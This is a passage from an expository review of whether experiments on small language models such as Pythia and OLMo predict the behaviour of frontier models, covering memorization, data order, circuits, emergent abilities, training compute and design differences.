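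A developer who worries about private text in the training data might train a small model first and check what it memorizes. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this with Pythia. Using the 32-token test of exact copying described earlier, they compared each smaller model with the 12B model on two measures:

precision = sequences both models memorized ÷ sequences the smaller model memorized

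recall = sequences both models memorized ÷ sequences the 12B model memorized

The last column of the table is recall divided by precision, which equals the number of sequences the smaller model memorized divided by the number the 12B model memorized.

| Smaller model | Precision | Recall | Sequences memorized, relative to 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 95.6% | 19.7% | 21% |
| 160M | 94.8% | 28.9% | 30% |
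| 410M | 94.0% | 40.1% | 43% |
| 1.0B | 93.1% | 51.2% | 55% |
| 1.4B | 92.6% | 55.4% | 60% |
| 2.8B | 90.9% | 65.8% | 72% |
| 6.9B | 88.4% | 79.5% | 90% |

Small models mostly memorize a subset of what the 12B model memorizes, so if a small model memorizes a passage, the 12B model almost certainly will too. But the developer needs to know which passages the 12B model won't memorize, and the small models can't reliably predict that. The 1.4B model had not memorized 45% of the sequences that the 12B model did. Recall is low because the smaller models memorize fewer sequences, as the last column shows. The 70M model memorized only about a fifth as many as the 12B model, so its recall could not have exceeded 21% even if the 12B model had memorized every one of them.

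Stopping the large model's training early doesn't help much either. On sequences that all the 12B model's checkpoints had already processed, recall was 50% after 16% of training and passed 90% only after 86%. An earlier draft reported much higher recall for these checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code.

This is consistent with Lesci and colleagues' finding that memorization is predictable across model sizes, because their finding concerns averages over batches. Researchers can use a small model to estimate how memorization changes with the learning rate or over time, but they may not be able to identify which passages are at risk.

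### Does data order matter less in larger models?

Size can also change how much a model's early training affects what it learns later. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) call it primacy bias when early training on one kind of data makes a model worse at learning another kind. They first studied it in simple image classifiers. Some networks spent their first 30,000 updates on images with random labels, and others on correctly labelled images. All then trained for 120,000 more updates, three quarters of them on correct labels. Narrow networks that started with random labels ended up clearly less accurate, while in sufficiently wide networks the starting data made almost no difference.

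In language models, however, the penalty didn't disappear. Harwani and Zheng trained models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, some models trained on English and others on computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, every model trained on a mixture that was three quarters English. At all three sizes, the models that had started on other data ended with a higher loss on English. Harwani and Zheng attribute the penalty's persistence to the amount of text, which they increased with model size so that even the largest model would remain short of capacity.

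That explanation is doubtful. Under Harwani and Zheng's settings, the 1B model processed about 1.4 billion bytes, or 1.4 bytes per parameter. A token usually covers several bytes, so this is probably less than one token per parameter, compared with about 25 for Pythia 12B. The models that started with English also processed 2.3 times as much English in total, so their advantage may come from seeing more English rather than from seeing it first. Harwani and Zheng report that each phase was largely long enough for the loss to level off, which would weaken this objection, but a cleaner test would give both models the same text in different orders.

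The proposed remedy has the same ambiguity. Replacing 30% of updates with samples of the later text reduced the penalty in every 1B experiment, but it also gave the models more English. Loss over both kinds of text combined fell too, which is harder to explain by extra English alone. The experiments give a reason to suspect that small networks exaggerate the effects of data order, but they don't establish that this happens in language models.

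### Mechanisms that recur across sizes

Other findings persist from small models to larger ones. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a network that can reproduce its behaviour on a task. One task was to complete sentences like the earlier one in which John gives a drink to Mary. To test a candidate circuit, they replaced the signals in the rest of the network with signals from a sentence that called for the other name. If the network still preferred the right name, the circuit was sufficient. They accepted circuits that kept at least 80% of the model's performance and used no more than 5% of its connections.

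Researchers traced how Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B compute their answers to four simple tasks at many training checkpoints, and tested behaviour alone up to 12B. Across model sizes, the attention heads that copy the correct name emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, in the first 3% of training. The steps of the computation were also similar from 160M to 2.8B and stayed the same as training continued.

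The individual parts were less stable. In the 160M model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped at 30 billion, but the model kept performing the task. Larger models had circuits with more parts, including a type of head for detecting repeated words that was missing from the 160M model's circuit. The mid-sized models, from 410M to 2.8B, learned the name task fastest, and the 6.9B and 12B models learned it about as slowly as the 160M model. A researcher could therefore expect to find the same method in a larger model, but not in the same place or with the same number of parts.

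All the Pythia models process the same text in the same order, which may be why they learn at similar points. In Olmo 3, by contrast, the learning of word forms took about ten times as many tokens to level off as in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues caution that their tasks are easy enough for small models, and that harder tasks may allow more than one method.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, compared the internal representations of Pythia 160M, 410M and 2.8B. The measure estimates how many independent directions a set of representations uses:

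effective dimension = exp(−Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the total strength along direction i. The result is 1 if all the strength lies along one direction and 10 if it is spread evenly over ten. On each of seven sets of test prompts, this number fell by 50% to 90% within the first 256 steps and then partly recovered. The rank correlation between the order of the seven sets at 160M and at 2.8B was 0.964, so the two orders differed only by a swap of one neighbouring pair.

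A harder task, logical deduction, shows the limit of this agreement. The 2.8B model's accuracy was zero through step 10,000 and reached 50% by the end of training, while the 410M model's accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. Yet the effective dimension dropped to a similar minimum in both models, 7.8 and 6.8, at the same step. Billa treats the drop and recovery as a precursor of the ability because they came about 49,000 steps before it in the 2.8B model. But the 410M model showed the same drop and recovery and never acquired the ability, so we can't use the pattern to predict which models will succeed.

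In data poisoning research published in 2025, the number of malicious documents needed for an attack stayed nearly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Ordinary memorization seems to work differently, as Wei and colleagues found that it depends on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the corpus.

### Can the small model do the task at all?

In most of these cases, the finding can be observed only in models that can do the task. The name-copying circuit recurs in models large enough to complete the sentences, and Tigges and colleagues left the 70M model out of that comparison because it never learned to do so. The frequency effect in multiplication is missing where models can't multiply. So before testing a cause in a small model, researchers should check that the unaltered model shows the behaviour well above chance. Otherwise, finding no effect isn't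 evidence about larger models.

Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the size of the effect carries over, and in these results the direction of the effect was more reliable than its size. The pronoun edits had more effect in the larger Pythia models, but with OLMo 2 they had more effect in the smaller model. When Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents relevant to exam questions, accuracy fell in both the 1B and 7B models, but it fell more in the 7B model on one exam and more in the 1B model on the other two.

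How well a finding extends to larger models also depends on whether it concerns an average or a single item. The share of text that a model memorizes changes smoothly with size, but whether it memorizes one particular letter or password doesn't. Khaddaj and colleagues found the same difference between average losses and losses on single examples.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Researchers call an ability emergent if it is absent in small models and appears suddenly beyond some size. If many abilities behave this way, experiments on small models will not reveal their causes. As Billa recounts the dispute, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) identified abilities that appear suddenly with scale, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) showed that the jump can come from how researchers score the models.

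Their argument is easiest to follow with a test that accepts only a completely correct answer. Suppose the answer has ten tokens and the model gets each right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

probability of a correct answer = p¹⁰

If p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of a correct answer goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. The model improves by the same amount each time, but its accuracy seems to jump at the end. A measure based on probabilities would show the progress from the start.

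Billa found this divergence while training small models on tasks such as sorting and arithmetic. The log-probability of the right answer crossed its midpoint threshold 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%, but accuracy at that earlier point was typically between 0 and 15%. Billa therefore still defines an ability by accuracy, because a model that gives the right answer a somewhat higher probability still can't do the task.

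Whether to measure probabilities or accuracy depends on the question. Probabilities are better for detecting whether an intervention moves a small model in some direction, as they often were for ranking corpora in DataDecide. For example, measuring the probability of the correct product might reveal a frequency effect in Pythia 160M that accuracy does not show. Accuracy is the right measure of whether a model can multiply. Probabilities can also improve for an uninteresting reason, such as more text on the topic in the training data.

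The choice of metric doesn't explain every sudden change. The memorization test requires 32 correct tokens in a row. If errors were independent, raising accuracy per token from 95% to 99% would raise the share of perfect continuations from 19% to 73%. But when Biderman and colleagues counted how many of the 32 tokens the largest models got right, they found far more perfect scores than independent errors would produce, so large models seem to memorize some passages as a whole. A threshold also can't turn steady improvement into decline, so something in the 410M model got worse when its score on logical deduction fell from 28% to 4%, unless the fall was noise.

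### Size is not the only thing that grows

Larger models usually also train on more text and different kinds of text. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied an ability that depends more on the amount and kind of training text than on parameter count. Its prompts define four word endings, for "small", "big", "one" and "many". They show three of the four combinations of size and number on made-up words, then ask for the fourth on a new word. Applying the definitions gives a different answer from copying the nearest example.

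Of 17 models, eight clearly preferred the correct answer, six clearly preferred the copied one, and three were in between. Pythia 12B copied, while two smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B, applied the definitions. The models are unrelated, so the comparison can't show which difference between them was responsible, but it shows that size alone doesn't determine the result.

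Checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B suggest that one reason is the length of training. Early in training, the nearest example influenced the model's choice more than the requested value ("many", for instance) did. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy passed chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began to write the correct form without a list of options at about 3.6 trillion. Every Pythia model stops at 300 billion tokens, so someone who compared all eight sizes could wrongly conclude that the ability requires more than 12 billion parameters.

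Training data matters too. Yang and colleagues taught SmolLM2, a 1.7B model, a skill that Pythia 12B lacks by continuing its training on a mixture with 3% synthetic documents that define endings and then use them. Within 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share of the two answers' combined probability fell from 82% to nearly zero. By then the model wrote the correct form 56% of the time, and by the end of training it almost always did. A control model that continued training on ordinary text kept copying. The gain was mostly limited to this kind of exercise and didn't extend to other tests of combining rules.

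### How far away are frontier models?

Training compute gives a rough measure of how far the models in these experiments are from the frontier. Epoch AI, an outside group, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. Newer frontier models may well have used more. The table compares this estimate with the compute for runs described earlier, calculated with the usual rule and counting only pretraining for the two Ai2 models.

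| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's estimated compute, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM baseline, 120M | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 430 million |
| PolyPythias, 410M | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 680,000 |
| Pythia 12B | 2.2 × 10²² | 23,000 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 8.2 × 10²² | 6,100 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 470 |

From Pythia's smallest model to its largest, compute grows by a factor of about 170. On a logarithmic scale, the step from there to Grok 4 is about twice as long. Suppose an intervention changes a score by 10 points in the smallest Pythia model and by 8 points in the largest. A straight line through these results predicts a change of 4 points at Grok 4's scale. If each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, the prediction has a standard error of

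√(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6 points

The result would then be compatible with either no effect or an effect as large as the one in Pythia. This calculation assumes that the trend continues linearly, which the multiplication results give little reason to expect.

### Differences in kind

Comparing frontier models with the research suites by compute alone misses differences in design and training. Each of these differences affects some questions much more than others.

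Reinforcement learning matters most for questions about behaviour, and less for questions about when a network learns grammar or common facts. Pythia's models learn only from fixed text, but in reinforcement learning a model also learns from its own attempts, so a change in pretraining can alter which attempts it makes and which habits training then strengthens. Even without reinforcement learning, post-training reversed one of Tice and colleagues' results. An experiment on pretraining data therefore describes an assistant's starting point, and researchers have to measure the data's effect on behaviour again after every later stage of training.

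Synthetic data makes it harder to find the origin of a behaviour. Counts of pronouns or numbers in web text describe Pythia's training data well, but not the training data of a model whose developers added billions of tokens written by another model. If a researcher removes every web page about a subject, the synthetic text may still cover it. The results on word endings also show that a small amount of purpose-written text can teach a model an ability it would otherwise learn late or not at all.

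In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. The model therefore has two parameter counts, the total and the number active for each token, and it isn't clear which to use when extrapolating from Pythia's model sizes. This is mainly a problem for predictions about memorization, which may depend on total capacity, and about circuits, since different tokens can take different routes. Comparisons between two training sets are probably less affected.

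Tools can let a system do things that its weights alone don't allow. With a calculator, a model could multiply rare numbers as well as common ones. With a search engine, it could find facts that its developers had filtered from the training data, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did answer well when the prompt contained the relevant passage. A filtering experiment on a model without tools therefore overstates how much the same filter would protect a system with tools, though it is still informative about what someone could extract from the weights alone.

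### What would justify an extrapolation?

Extrapolation is most convincing when researchers have measured an effect at several model sizes, know how it works, and have correctly predicted it in a larger model before testing it. No finding described here meets all three conditions. The circuit for completing names comes close to meeting the first two, because Tigges and colleagues traced the same steps at several sizes and confirmed them by intervening on the network. It would be surprising if a much larger transformer trained on ordinary text had no heads that copy names. But the researchers didn't look for the circuit in the 6.9B and 12B models, and the inference concerns a skill that nobody doubts large models have.

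Findings from small models may not extend to frontier models for reasons beyond the gap in compute. A clear trend in one suite can reverse in another, as happened with the pronoun edits. An effect may also depend on a feature of the training recipe that no experimenter varied, and frontier developers rarely publish their recipes. Small models are also more likely to give a false negative than a false positive. A positive result shows that a kind of text can produce a behaviour, and it may do so in larger models too, whereas a null result may only mean that the small model is incapable of the behaviour.

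Developers have published some successful predictions of large runs from small ones. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Ai2 reports that its forecast for its largest Olmicro model and its choice of data sources from short runs, both described earlier, also held up. OpenAI and Ai2's Olmicro team forecast how well a model would perform under a fixed recipe. A counterfactual training experiment requires a forecast of the difference that one change makes. That difference is usually much smaller than the model's score, so an error that would be acceptable in forecasting the score can easily hide it.

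Outsiders could test such forecasts on larger models than they have so far. At the training speed that Ettinger and colleagues report for Olmo 3 32B, replaying a billion tokens takes about 140 H100-hours. Ten such runs, five with an intervention and five without, would cost about $2,800 at $2 per H100-hour, if the optimizer state is available and the group can use enough GPUs at once. Researchers could measure an effect in the 1B and 7B models of OLMo 2, write down a prediction for 32 billion parameters, and then run the test. Even if the prediction held, it would remain untested at the scale of Grok 4, which used several hundred times as much training compute as the largest model tested.
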